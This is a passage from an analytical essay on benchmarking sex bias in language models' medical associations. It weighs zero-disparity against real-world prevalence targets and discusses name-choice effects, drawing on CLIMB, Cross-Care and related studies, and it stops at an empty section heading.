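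Choosing a different definition of fairness doesn't close the gap. Demographic parity, an older standard, requires only that predictions have the same distribution in each group, without any counterfactuals. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that the two standards are nearly equivalent, while the title of *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) states the opposing view. The dispute hardly matters for a prompt with no patient record, because there is nothing to hold fixed except the diagnosis and the sex. Both standards then require P(D | female) = P(D | male), which makes the diagnosis independent of sex.

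The derivation assumes that a model's probabilities are consistent with Bayes' rule. They may not be, since each prompt produces its own set of probabilities. A tester who cares about P(D | female) and P(D | male) would do better to measure them directly. *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (2025) comes close by comparing the probabilities of various illnesses after "a woman" and after "a man". A general preference for men's names can't affect that comparison, because the model never chooses a name.

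### Correcting for a general preference

Testers who want to keep the direction of CLIMB's test can subtract the general preference. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019) showed how to do this in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* for BERT, an older kind of language model that fills in blanks. To test the word "programmer", they measured the probability of "he" in the blank of "___ is a programmer". They then blanked out "programmer" as well to get the probability of "he" when no occupation is named. The score for "he" is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second. They did the same for "she" and took the difference between the two scores.

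Applied to a diagnosis, with the female score first, the corrected measure is

ln(P(female | D) / P(female)) − ln(P(male | D) / P(male))

It is zero exactly when independence holds. The table compares it with the uncorrected disparity for four invented models.

| Model | Female to male names in general | After "hypertension" | Sex-only AssocMAD | Corrected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40 to 60 | 40 to 60 | 0.2 | 0 |
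| B | 40 to 60 | 50 to 50 | 0 | +0.41 |
| C | 50 to 50 | 40 to 60 | 0.2 | −0.41 |
| D | 50 to 50 | 50 to 50 | 0 | 0 |

AssocMAD gives A and C the same score, although only C associates hypertension with men in particular. It also gives B the same perfect score as D.

The correction doesn't make bias disappear. Kurita and colleagues still found statistically significant associations in all five categories they tested, including the familiar one between men and careers. *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes* (2020) and *Hurtful Words* (2020) use the same calculation. For *Hurtful Words*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (a different group from the one behind CLIMB) trained a BERT model on intensive-care notes from a Boston hospital and turned real notes into fill-in-the-blank sentences about conditions such as heart disease, diabetes, hypertension and HIV. The corrected scores still differed significantly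 between the genders.

CLIMB makes no such correction, although the method was already five years old. To add one, its testers would need a prompt without a diagnosis, perhaps "This condition is related to the name:". The wording matters because another neutral prompt could give a different general preference. They could instead measure how far the female share for each diagnosis departs from the model's average over the whole catalogue.

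### Is a general preference a bias too?

A defender of the zero target can reply that model A's score of 0.2 is fair. About half of all people are women, so a model that produces a man's name 60% of the time, whatever the subject, is treating men as the default. That seems to me to be a bias in the ordinary sense of the word, but it is a bias in the model's default assumption about a person's sex, and it contains no information about any disease.

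Researchers on machine translation already measure a model's default gender separately from its use of gender cues. Italian has no neutral word for most professions, so a model that translates "the developer" into Italian has to pick a gender. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "Prior Bias" for the model's choice when the English sentence says only "they". A separate test switches the pronoun between "he" and "she" and checks whether the translation follows. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 got both versions right in 13.1% of pairs. A model built from it, with further training on translation and following instructions, got both right in 36.7% and had a weaker masculine default.

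A default can even contradict a stereotype. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) describes four models that had to guess the sex of people in ambiguous pictures. The models called hairdressers male 88% to 97% of the time, although 92% of American hairdressers are women. When a default and a stereotype conflict, a single score that combines them may hide both, as it does for model B.

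A male default and an association between men and one particular disease call for different responses from a developer. A male default could do harm when a model has to invent a patient, for example for a teaching case, and the remedy would have to cover names and pronouns in general. It gives no reason to expect a different diagnosis for a real patient whose sex is on record, because P(D | female) and P(D | male) are equal when diagnosis is independent of sex. An association between men and one disease does give a reason to expect different diagnoses, and the medical text in the training data would be the natural place to look for its source.

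The argument for zero therefore needs a further premise, that a model with no information about a person should assign equal probability to women's and men's names. This is a reasonable requirement, and real models may well not meet it. With no sex stated, the four chatbots in Tsintsiper and colleagues' study chose "female" for 36% to 70% of the same cases. But a handful of prompts without any diagnosis would be enough to test whether a model meets the requirement. Running 91,094 diagnoses through a model adds information only if the tester compares the female share across diagnoses.

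### When fairness requires recognising a difference

A broader objection is that equal treatment is often the wrong goal. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) point out that American conscription has applied to men and not to women, so a model that treats the sexes alike on this subject is mistaken. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and judged that 32 rest on the idea that any difference between groups is unfair. They suggest that this idea appeals partly because testers can easily swap the group and check for a change on a large scale, without considering the context. A target of zero is practical for the same reason, but it also lets testers overlook context that matters.

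Wang and colleagues sort benchmarks into three classes:

| Class | What the question asks for | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Descriptive | A fact about the world as it is | Which group is overrepresented in this occupation? |
| Normative | A judgement based on a stated value | Which of these two assumptions would do more harm? |
| Correlation | An association, with no indication of whether it should reflect the world as it is or as it should be | Complete "The woman worked as" |

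They then built eight benchmarks, four descriptive and four normative, with 2,000 questions each. Half the questions call for distinguishing between two groups, and half call for treating them the same. "Difference awareness" is the share of questions in the first half that a model answers correctly, and a model that guesses will score about one third. A second measure, "contextual awareness", falls when the model also draws distinctions where it shouldn't.

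Wang and colleagues tested ten models from five families, including Llama 3.1 and Mistral, in late 2024. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o had nearly perfect scores on two popular fairness benchmarks but rarely scored above 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. On three of the larger models, prompting for unbiased answers nearly always made difference awareness worse. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was. Prompting the models to notice differences led them to draw distinctions where none belonged.

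Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) dispute the explanation in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* They argue that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment as a shortcut when they have to judge the situation and answer in one step. They first asked each model whether the situation justified a distinction, then asked for its answer. This method gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of the 40 combinations of ten models and the four normative benchmarks. Both studies used multiple-choice questions about society and neither covered disease, so their scores are weak evidence of how models handle lupus or gout.

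### Does the objection reach truly neutral diagnoses?

CLIMB's association test belongs in the correlation class. Its prompt is about which name a diagnosis "is related to" and doesn't specify whether the answer should follow disease rates, an ideal of equality or another standard. Wang and colleagues put *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes*, which also measures associations in template sentences, in the same class. They consider such tests useful for finding places that need a closer look but too vague to show whether a model recognises differences properly. They accept that testers can choose a baseline to compare the results with. Zero is one such baseline, but nothing in the prompt justifies choosing it.

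For a neutral diagnosis, the vagueness is harmless. If a disease is equally common in women and men, a model should associate it equally with both, whether the model is meant to describe the world as it is or to follow an ideal of equal treatment. There is no difference to recognise, and Wang and colleagues' benchmarks require equal treatment in half their questions, so their objection doesn't apply to cases like this.

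For lupus, however, the two readings imply different targets. A model that describes the world should lean heavily towards women, while one that follows the ideal shouldn't lean at all, and nothing in the prompt indicates which is wanted. CLIMB checks whether models favour the correct sex for diagnoses that only one sex can have, which resembles the half of Wang and colleagues' questions that call for a distinction. But it has no such check for the many diseases that both sexes get at different rates. A model that had learned nothing about the link between sex and lupus, and had no general preference for either sex's names, would get a perfect score on lupus.

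## Should the target be real-world prevalence instead?

The main alternative to the zero target is the prevalence target, under which a model's associations should match how often each sex has a disease. A model can then fail by associating a disease with one sex too weakly as well as too strongly.

The case for using real-world prevalence as the target usually starts from someone who wants an accurate answer. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) imagine a tired 45-year-old woman, a non-smoker with a body mass index of 29, who asks a chatbot for her baseline probability of having diabetes. The right answer depends on how common diabetes is among women like her. When they compared models with ten large US datasets on subjects such as health, work and crime, the models' answers matched the real distributions poorly. The prevalence target is therefore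 demanding, and training on a large amount of text does not ensure that a model meets it.

### How prevalence affects a diagnosis

Suppose that 0.9% of the women and 0.1% of the men who come to some clinic have a disease. A doctor can combine these rates with a patient's findings by using Bayes' rule in its odds form:

odds after the findings = odds before the findings × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the findings are in people with the disease than in people without it. We assume this ratio is the same for both sexes. The odds of disease before any findings are 0.009 / 0.991, or about 0.0091, for a woman and 0.001 / 0.999, or about 0.0010, for a man.

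| | Woman | Man |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before any findings | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Findings that multiply the odds by 1,000 | 90% | 50% |
| Findings that multiply the odds by 100,000 | 99.9% | 99.0% |

Counting people makes the middle row easier to believe. If everyone with the disease has the findings, along with one in 1,000 of the others, then a group of 100,000 women and 100,000 men would include 900 sick women and about 100 healthy women with the findings, but 100 sick men and about 100 healthy men. A doctor who ignored sex would count 1,000 sick people among the roughly 1,200 with the findings and tell each of them that the probability of disease was 83%. This is a little low for the women and much too high for the men.

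Exaggerating the difference can be worse than ignoring it. Suppose a model treats the disease as almost exclusively female and puts the rate in men at 0.001%, a hundredth of the true figure. With the weaker findings, it would give a sick man a probability of 1% instead of 50%. With the stronger findings, it would give him 50%, whereas a doctor who ignored sex would give him 99.8%.

If the disease instead affects 0.5% of each sex, the weaker findings lead to 83% for everyone, and a patient's sex adds nothing.

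### Turning prevalence into a score

A tester can express the prevalence target on the same scale as the signed sex disparity. Let rF be the share of women who have the disease and rM the share of men. In a population with equal numbers of each,

target disparity = (rF − rM) / (rF + rM)

For the clinic's disease, the target is (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8. When the rates are equal, the target is zero. The two standards therefore differ only for diseases that are more common in one sex.

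The model's error is its actual disparity minus the target. Here are three invented models on a disease with a target of 0.8:

| Female share of the association scores | Signed disparity | Error against prevalence | Error against zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | −0.80 | 0 |
| 90% | +0.80 | 0 | +0.80 |
| 99% | +0.98 | +0.18 | +0.98 |

The zero target ranks the uninformed model first and the exaggerating model last, though only slightly behind the accurate one. The calculation needs the sign of the disparity, which AssocMAD discards, because a disparity of 0.8 towards men would be a serious mistake here.

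A general preference for one sex's names can also distort this comparison, but Kurita and colleagues' corrected score removes that preference. If a model's probabilities obey Bayes' rule, the corrected score equals ln(P(D | female) / P(D | male)), so its prevalence target is ln(rF / rM). That is about 2.2 for a disease nine times as common in women and zero for a neutral one. Another advantage is that this target doesn't depend on the numbers of women and men in the population.

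### Cross-Care

*Cross-Care*, by Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024), is the main early study comparing models' associations with real disease rates. They put keywords for 89 diseases and for several ethnic and gender groups into ten sentence templates, such as "{disease} patients are usually {group} in America". For each disease, they averaged a model's raw scores over the templates and ranked the groups.

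These templates suit a prevalence target better than CLIMB's "is related to the name" does, because they make a factual claim about a particular country. A model that leans towards women after "lupus patients are usually" is right.

Chen and colleagues searched the literature for real-world prevalence figures for all 89 diseases and found that more than two thirds had seriously inconsistent reporting. Only 15 had usable official figures, which came from a national health survey. The 89 diseases are fairly well known, so the share with good data is presumably much smaller among the 91,094 codes that CLIMB treats as neutral.

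On those 15 diseases, the models' rankings matched real-world prevalence poorly, with rank correlations from −0.73 to 0.33, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order. This result probably reflects ethnicity more than sex. With only two sexes to rank, the correlation for a single disease must be either 1 or −1, so values in between must come from the ethnic groups or from averaging over several diseases.

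Chen and colleagues also counted how often disease words appear near demographic words in The Pile, a public collection of 825 gigabytes of English text. Men were the most frequently mentioned gender for 59 of the 89 diseases. The models' associations followed such differences in the text, whatever the models' size or design. But counting nearby words is a crude measure, since "he" in a passage about a disease may refer to the doctor.

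*Seeds of Stereotypes* (Hansen, Andersen and colleagues, 2024), a forerunner of this work, searched a text collection that imitates the training data of the first Llama model. Of the gender words that appeared within a 100-word window around one of 18 diseases, 56% were male, although men are 49% of the US population. But the pattern varied by disease. Compared with real-world prevalence, women were overrepresented in text about HIV and underrepresented in text about rheumatoid arthritis.

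Chen and colleagues tested Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen1.5 models in English, Spanish, French and Chinese. Some had gone through alignment, which trains a model to follow instructions and suit human preferences, and some had extra training on biomedical text. The alignment methods barely reduced the inconsistencies between languages. Disease rates in America are the same whatever language the question is in, so if a model ranks men first in one language and women first in another, at least one of its answers must be wrong.

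Rankings also don't measure the size of the difference between the sexes. A model that puts the female share of lupus patients at 51% and one that puts it at 100% both rank the sexes correctly.

### When models invent the patients

Researchers can measure the error by having a model write many patient cases and counting the men and women. In *Women do not have heart attacks!*, Ducel, Hiebel and colleagues (2025) did this in French with seven open-weight models, including two Llama 3.1 models and a medically adapted Mistral. They first trained all seven on 2,048 real clinical cases, 51% of them about men and 48% about women. Each model then wrote cases for ten disorders from a list of clinical findings. A third of the prompts specified a male patient, a third a female patient and a third neither. The models wrote 100 cases for each combination of model, disorder and prompt type, for a total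 of 21,000.

French marks gender in many nouns and adjectives, so a program could identify the patient's gender from the grammar. Its labels matched a human reader's in 98% of 350 sampled cases.

When the prompt gave no gender, 64.4% of the generated cases were about men and 33.5% about women, even though the training cases were almost balanced. Ducel and colleagues judged the results against both an even split and real-world prevalence. In the table, the generated shares come from their ratios of men to women, and the last two columns give the distance in percentage points from an even split and from the real share.

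| Disorder | Real share of men | Generated share of men | Distance from even | Distance from real share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart attack | 60% | 89% | 39 | 29 |
| COVID-19 | 62% | 79% | 29 | 17 |
| Colon cancer | 50% | 76% | 26 | 26 |
| Sickle-cell anaemia | 47% | 87% | 37 | 40 |
| Depression | 33% | 64% | 14 | 31 |
| Bladder cancer | 80% | 83% | 33 | 3 |
| Breast cancer | 1% | 11% | 39 | 10 |

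For heart attacks, the models wrote roughly 8.1 men for every woman, against a real ratio of 1.5, which is biased whether the target is zero disparity or real-world prevalence. The two standards give very different results for bladder cancer and depression. For bladder cancer, the models were close to the real ratio but far from an equal split. For depression, their fairly modest lean towards men is a much larger error when measured against prevalence, because most patients are women.

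The prevalence comparison is flawed because the prompts included a patient's age and findings, while the real shares cover patients of all ages. Men tend to have heart attacks earlier than women, so for a patient of 50 the correct share of men would be above 60%. This might explain part of the excess for heart attacks, but not the result on sickle-cell anaemia, which is inherited and affects men and women about equally.

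*Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test in which the prompts named only a disease. Seven open-weight models from the Llama 2, Qwen and Yi families each wrote 1,000 synthetic health records for each of 20 diseases, 140,000 in all. Huang and colleagues use prevalence as the target, defining gender bias as a departure from the real US ratio. The figures for the two Llama 2 models cover five of the diseases. The shares don't add up to 100% because some records didn't give a sex.

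| Disease | Real share of men | Llama 2 7B, men / women | Llama 2 13B, men / women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lupus | 10.7% | 0.8% / 93.4% | 0% / 93.7% |
| Major depressive disorder | 36.7% | 45.1% / 44.7% | 8.1% / 84.8% |
| Huntington disease | 50.0% | 78.9% / 20.8% | 91.1% / 7.7% |
| Hypertension | 52.2% | 84.8% / 14.9% | 95.7% / 4.2% |
| HIV | 81.1% | 67.8% / 8.1% | 78.9% / 0.3% |

The smaller model's depression records are split almost evenly between women and men. That would satisfy a zero target, but it puts women 19 points below their share of real-world cases. The larger model overstates that share by 21 points.

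Llama 2 13B ranked the correct sex first for all sixteen listed diseases with unequal rates, so a ranking-based measure would give it a perfect score on those, even though it overstated men's share of patients by up to 43 points. Its output was roughly what would result from taking the sex that has each disease more often, or men when there was a tie, and making nearly every patient that sex. The results for Huntington disease and hypertension matter most for the zero target, because zero is correct or nearly correct for those two diseases and the model missed it by a wide margin.

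Missing data can hide an error of this kind. For HIV, 78.9% of the model's records were about men, only 2.2 points below the real figure. But more than a fifth of the records gave no sex, and among those that did, 99.6% were about men. Hansen and colleagues had found women overrepresented in online text about HIV, so counting words in the training text would not have predicted this skew toward men.

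Huang and colleagues conclude that larger models exaggerate more, but they note that the trend was not statistically significant. Yi-34B, the largest model, was an exception for multiple sclerosis, where 77.7% of its patients were women, against a real share of 75.8%. The smallest, Qwen-1.8B, came close to the real ratio for hypertension, but more than a third of its records were incomplete or irrelevant.

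Closed models make similar errors. In 2024, Travis Zack and colleagues compared patient cases written by GPT-4 with US disease rates and found that the model misrepresented both sexes and several ethnic groups. Krieger, Hameed and colleagues adapted those prompts to 15 heart and blood-vessel conditions in *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms* (2025). They collected 15,000 cases each from GPT-4 and the newer GPT-4o. GPT-4 overrepresented men in 14 of the 15 conditions, by an average of 30 percentage points. Its heart failure patients were 90% male, compared with about 50% in reality. GPT-4o overrepresented men in 11 conditions, by an average of 19 points, and women in the other four, by 17.

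These models are all fairly old by now. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) reports a similar failure in mental health simulations, where 28,800 responses from four models did not resemble the epidemiology of any real population, although, as the title suggests, each simulated patient can be believable.

### How much of the exaggeration comes from sampling?

A count of generated patients doesn't directly measure a model's probabilities, because the software's settings also affect which tokens it picks. The most important setting is temperature. At a temperature of 1, the software picks each token with the probability the model gives it. A temperature of T raises the odds between two tokens to the power 1/T, so lower temperatures favour the more likely tokens.

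Krieger and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, which explains only a small part of GPT-4o's excess of men among heart attack patients. If the model's internal probabilities matched the real share of men, 61%, and a single token settled the patient's sex, this temperature would raise the share to 65%. The odds of 61 to 39 are about 1.56, and 1.56 to the power 1/0.7 is about 1.9, which corresponds to 65%. GPT-4o actually wrote 93% men, which would require an internal probability of around 86%.

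When Tsintsiper and colleagues forced four chatbots to guess patients' sex at a temperature of 0.5, all four called every cardiology patient male and every psychiatry patient female. They argue that real sex ratios of about 1.5 or 2 to 1 can't explain such uniform answers. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, so 2 to 1 becomes 4 to 1, or an 80% chance of choosing the more likely sex. Each chatbot answered ten times per vignette, so even a single cardiology vignette would give 40 answers, and the chance of all 40 being male would be 0.8^40, about 1 in 7,500. The chatbots' preferences must therefore have been stronger than 2 to 1, though some conditions do have steeper sex ratios.

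With an open-weight model, the tester can read the probabilities directly instead of sampling outputs. An association test is therefore a cleaner check of what the model has learned about prevalence than a count of generated cases, though the count better indicates what users will get.

### When the statistics are biased

The main objection to the prevalence target is that recorded prevalence depends on who gets a diagnosis. Ducel and colleagues raise this against their own second standard. Doctors more often overlook heart attacks in women, and osteoporosis and depression in men, so a model that reproduced the official figures could help keep those patients overlooked. Krieger and colleagues explain that women's heart symptoms are less often the "classic" ones, and doctors may put them down to anxiety.

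Suppose 1,000 men and 800 women in a region have heart attacks, and doctors recognise 90% of the men's and 75% of the women's. The records will show 900 men and 600 women, making men 60% of recorded cases when their true share is 56%. If hospitals used a model trained to match these records to decide whom to test, they would find fewer of the women's heart attacks, and the next set of records might understate women's share even more.

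Underdiagnosis is a good reason to distrust the precision of a prevalence figure, but a weaker reason to abandon prevalence as the target. In the example, it moves the share by four points. Ducel and colleagues' models made 89% of heart attack patients men, which is 29 points above the recorded share and 33 above the hypothetical true share, so correcting the statistics would make the models look worse. Even if heart attacks were equally common in both sexes, doctors would have to recognise them in women only two thirds as often as in men to produce a 60 to 40 record, and the models would then be off by 39 points.

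Depression is a harder case because the correction goes the other way. Men are 33% of recorded patients, but the models made 64% of patients male. If doctors miss many depressed men, part of that gap reflects missed diagnoses rather than model error.

The target also depends on the source. For hypertension in the United States, Huang and colleagues put the share of men at 52% and Krieger and colleagues at about 49%, so the two figures differ on which sex has it more often. For colon cancer, the share of men is 50% in Ducel and colleagues' French data and 57% in Huang and colleagues' American data. A tolerance around the target, such as 48% to 53% men for hypertension, would allow for differences of this size. Llama 2 13B, at 96%, would fall outside any plausible range.

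Survey data has the same problem to some extent. The national survey behind Cross-Care's figures generally asks people whether a health professional has ever told them they have a condition, so it misses people who have the condition but were never diagnosed.

Switching to a zero target would improve the baseline for a disease whose recorded sex difference comes entirely from doctors' habits, but make it much worse for lupus.

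Ducel and colleagues also object that real differences in prevalence may have social causes. Women are more exposed to poverty and violence, for example, which raises their risk of depression. This doesn't undermine the use of prevalence in diagnosis, because the risk is higher whatever the cause. The cause does matter when a model explains the difference, because Hansen and colleagues warn that such associations can make social causes look like inborn ones.

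### Which target fits which use?

Hansen and colleagues conclude that no single distribution is ideal and that the right one depends on what a model is for. The answer differs for each of the three uses below.

An association test should use real-world prevalence as its target for any disease with trustworthy figures, because it measures what a model has learned, which can include real sex ratios. For diseases with good evidence of equal rates, the target is zero disparity. Where no good figures exist, as for 74 of Cross-Care's 89 diseases, a tester can report the disparity but has no basis for calling it an error. The prompt should also make clear, as Cross-Care's templates do, that it is about how common a disease is.

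The people who commission synthetic cases should decide the mix of men and women. If the cases will stand in for a real population, such as records for testing hospital software, the mix should follow prevalence. A teaching collection may need a different mix. Men are 0.7% of breast cancer patients, so about half of representative collections of 100 cases would include no men, and students might never see one. A teacher could reasonably include five. Ducel and colleagues recommend stating the patient's gender in each prompt, which would let users set whatever mix they need. Someone would still have to check the output, because the models they tested ignored the stated gender in about 12% of cases overall and 24% of breast cancer cases.

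Neither target is enough for diagnosing a single patient, because the correct answer depends on the findings as well as the prevalence. In the clinic example, the correct gap between a woman and a man shrinks from 40 points to less than one as the evidence gets stronger. A model that shifted its answer by the same amount for every woman would be wrong most of the time.

This makes counterfactual swaps hard to interpret when the disease isn't sex-neutral. Krieger and colleagues took 50 real notes from heart and blood-vessel patients, changed only the gender and asked GPT-4o for ten likely diagnoses, 100 times per version. Accuracy differed significantly in 11 of the 50 cases, with the female version doing worse in eight and better in three. The largest difference was for an abdominal aortic aneurysm, which had an average rank of 9.1 for the woman and 6.2 for the man. But such aneurysms are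 several times as common in men, so a doctor with the same inconclusive note should also rate one as less likely in a woman. Every patient in the sample had the recorded disease, so even a proper use of prevalence would lower accuracy for one sex. To tell whether GPT-4o gave sex too much weight, the test would also need patients who turned out not to have an aneurysm.

GPT-4o also ranked anxiety or panic disorder higher for the woman in four of the 11 cases. Prevalence is a less convincing justification there. Women have more recorded anxiety disorders, but some of those records may be of heart patients whose doctors mistook their symptoms for anxiety.

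Calibration by sex is a more suitable standard for individual patients. Among the women to whom a model gives a 50% probability, half should have the disease, and the same should hold for the men. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) applies a version of this to emergency triage, checking whether women and men at the same urgency level later needed hospital care equally often. DeepSeek-V3.1 tied for the best result of five models, with a gap of at most 1.3 points at any level. But it was also the most lopsided of the five when the patient's sex was swapped, with a ratio of 2.15 between changes in one direction and changes in the other. These results are compatible because, if sex carries real information about risk, a well-calibrated model has to change some of its answers when the sex changes, as the 90% and 50% in the clinic example show. However, good calibration on average doesn't prove that each change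 was justified.

A clinic also shouldn't assume that a model is using real rates when it responds to a patient's sex or ethnicity. *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025) found that language models predicted risk better overall when they had demographic details. But when the researchers asked about diabetes, they got one answer that the disease was more common in White Americans than in other groups, and another that it was more common in Black and Hispanic Americans. Where a difference in prevalence is large enough to affect a diagnosis, putting the actual rates in the prompt would be safer than relying on the model's memory of them.

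## Does a non-zero score show that a model is biased?

A non-zero score does not by itself show that a model is biased. Even when a disease is equally common in women and men, so that zero is the right target, a model can score above zero because it prefers some names to others whatever the prompt, or because the testers happened to pick unusual names. A model with no sex bias would almost never score exactly zero. The calculations below use figures from Zhang and colleagues' paper to check roughly how much this matters, but the calculations themselves are not in the paper.

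### A check with known answers

It makes sense to test the association score first on diagnoses where the correct sex is known. CLIMB has 3,645 of these, the codes on its female-only and male-only lists. For each code, Zhang and colleagues recorded whether the model had a higher association score for the correct sex. A good model should be right nearly every time on both lists, so the shares it gets right on the two lists should add up to almost 2. The last column of the table shows this sum.

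| Model | Correct on female-only codes | Correct on male-only codes | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Instruct v0.1 7B | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Mistral Instruct v0.2 7B | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Mistral Instruct v0.3 7B | 0.63 | 0.53 | 1.16 |
| BioMistral DARE 7B | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Mistral Instruct v0.1 46.7B | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Meditron 7B | 0.26 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
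| Asclepius 7B | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 0.94 | 0.14 | 1.08 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.96 |
| Llama 3 Instruct 8B | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.83 |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3 Instruct 70B | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.78 |

The sums run from 0.77 to 1.16, with an average of 0.96. A model that ignored the diagnosis completely would get a sum of 1. It would score women's names higher on the same share of codes, q, in both lists. It would then be correct on q of the female-only codes and 1 − q of the male-only codes, and these add up to 1 whatever q is.

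Llama 2 Chat 7B is the clearest case, because it favoured men's names after practically every prompt, whether the diagnosis was a complication of pregnancy or a disease of the prostate. Llama 3 Instruct 8B favoured women's names on 80% of the female-only codes and 97% of the male-only ones. Mistral Instruct v0.3, the best of the thirteen models, favoured women's names on 63% of the female-only codes and 47% of the male-only ones. That difference is in the right direction but much smaller than medical knowledge would produce.

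Zhang and colleagues noticed that these results look odd. Their explanation is that the sexes' scores usually differ only slightly, so a model probably fails to recognise the diagnoses as sex-specific, rather than strongly preferring the wrong sex. The calculations support the idea that the models fail to make the distinction. But if the differences were small and haphazard, a model would be right about half the time on each list. Being right 0% of the time on one list and 99% on the other requires a consistent lean towards one sex. That lean is not necessarily small in relative terms. Llama 2 Chat 7B has a sex-only AssocMAD of 0.39 on neutral diagnoses, which corresponds to a ratio of about 2.3 to 1.

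The most likely explanation is that models rank certain names higher regardless of the medical term. If a model ranks men's names first after both "pregnancy" and "prostate", it presumably does the same after "hypertension", so we can learn little from its hypertension score about how it treats that diagnosis in particular.

The sums below 0.85 need a further explanation, because those models did worse than if they had ignored the diagnosis. Most female-only codes probably concern pregnancy and birth, so one possibility is that the name after the prompt is the baby's.

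This check is limited because it counts only which sex is ahead. Suppose women's names had a 40% share of the association scores after prompts about the prostate and 49% after prompts about the ovaries. The model would have learned something real, but the check would still count it as favouring men both times, giving a sum of exactly 1. Comparing the average female share on the two lists would reveal the difference, but Zhang and colleagues don't publish those averages.

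### Is the model at fault, or the test?

A model with 70 billion parameters has very likely learned that prostate cancer is a male disease, but the prompt "is related to the name:" probably fails to elicit that knowledge. The prompt may even lead it to give the name of the doctor who first described the disease, and most of those doctors were men.

*Lost in Translation* (2026), which compares bias scores across languages, checks for this kind of failure by putting a sentence asserting that stereotypes are true before every test item. The bias scores rose. If they hadn't, a low score would have meant nothing. Sex-specific diagnoses can provide the same check for an association test. A prompt that can't get a model to tell pregnancy from prostate disease is unlikely to measure subtler links accurately, so testers should first try several prompts on the sex-specific codes and keep one that works.

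### Why models prefer some names

Some names are more common than others in the training text. A tokenizer tends to keep common names whole and split rare ones, so the number of tokens in a name is a rough sign of how common it is. An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, counted the tokens in 5,748 first names from American voter records, using the tokenizer of BERT, an older fill-in-the-blank model. White names and men's names were much more likely than others to be a single token.

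They then tested whether token count affects a model's behaviour separately from sex and ethnicity. They put 686 names, up to 30 for each combination of sex, ethnicity and token count, into multiple-choice questions about social situations where the name shouldn't matter. For each name, they recorded which words in the wrong answers tended to mislead the model. From these patterns alone, a simple classifier could tell one-token White men's names from one-token White women's names with more than 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. It could also separate one-token names from longer names of the same sex and ethnicity, usually almost perfectly.

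An apparent difference between the sexes may partly be a difference between common and rare names. The study's questions weren't medical, and the effects were weaker in two other models, RoBERTa and GPT-2. The study also shows that one list of names isn't quite the same test for every model, because "Nancy" is one token for BERT and two for GPT-2.

CLIMB's association score already accounts for names that are split into several tokens. But a name that is common in the training text is likely to have a high probability after almost any prompt.

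### What happens when the names change

Zhang and colleagues repeated their eight-group test with only the most popular name in each group, then with the top two, three and four. The table gives the average AssocMAD for five models. The second row is a prediction for Mistral Instruct v0.2, explained below.

| Names per group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Instruct v0.2 7B | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
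| Prediction if the gaps were all name noise | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Meditron 7B | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Asclepius 7B | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.77 |

We can split a name's probability into a part shared by its group and a part specific to that name. Averaging over more names leaves the group part unchanged, but the name-specific parts partly cancel. If the name-specific parts are independent, their average over n names varies about 1/√n as much as a single one does. A score made up entirely of name-specific parts should therefore fall to 1/√5, or 45%, of its starting value when the number of names rises from one to five.

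Mistral Instruct v0.2's score falls slightly further than that, from 0.54 to 0.20. A large difference between the groups that held across names would have kept the score higher. So most of this model's score with one name per group seems to have come from the particular names, and some of the score that remains with five names probably does too.

Llama 2 Chat 7B's score ends almost exactly where it started, but it drops to 0.55 with two names per group and then jumps to 0.87 with three. These changes suggest that the group difference depends on which names are chosen. Adding ordinary names should bring the groups closer together, so at least one of the third-ranked names must be far more probable than the names before it. Such a name can dominate its group's average and keep that group ahead.

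The 1/√n comparison is rough because Zhang and colleagues added names in order of popularity instead of drawing them at random, and each set contains the one before it. The rule also works poorly when a few names dominate. The scores cover eight groups and mix sex with ethnicity, and there is no published version for sex alone.

Zhang and colleagues write that their main observations hold for any number of baby names. Most do, but those that depend on Llama 2 Chat 7B do not. With one or two names per group, that model scores lower than both the 70-billion-parameter version and the medically adapted Asclepius. With three or more, it scores higher than both. Larger size and medical training therefore appear to reduce bias only when the testers use at least three names per group.

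### Why an unbiased model wouldn't score zero

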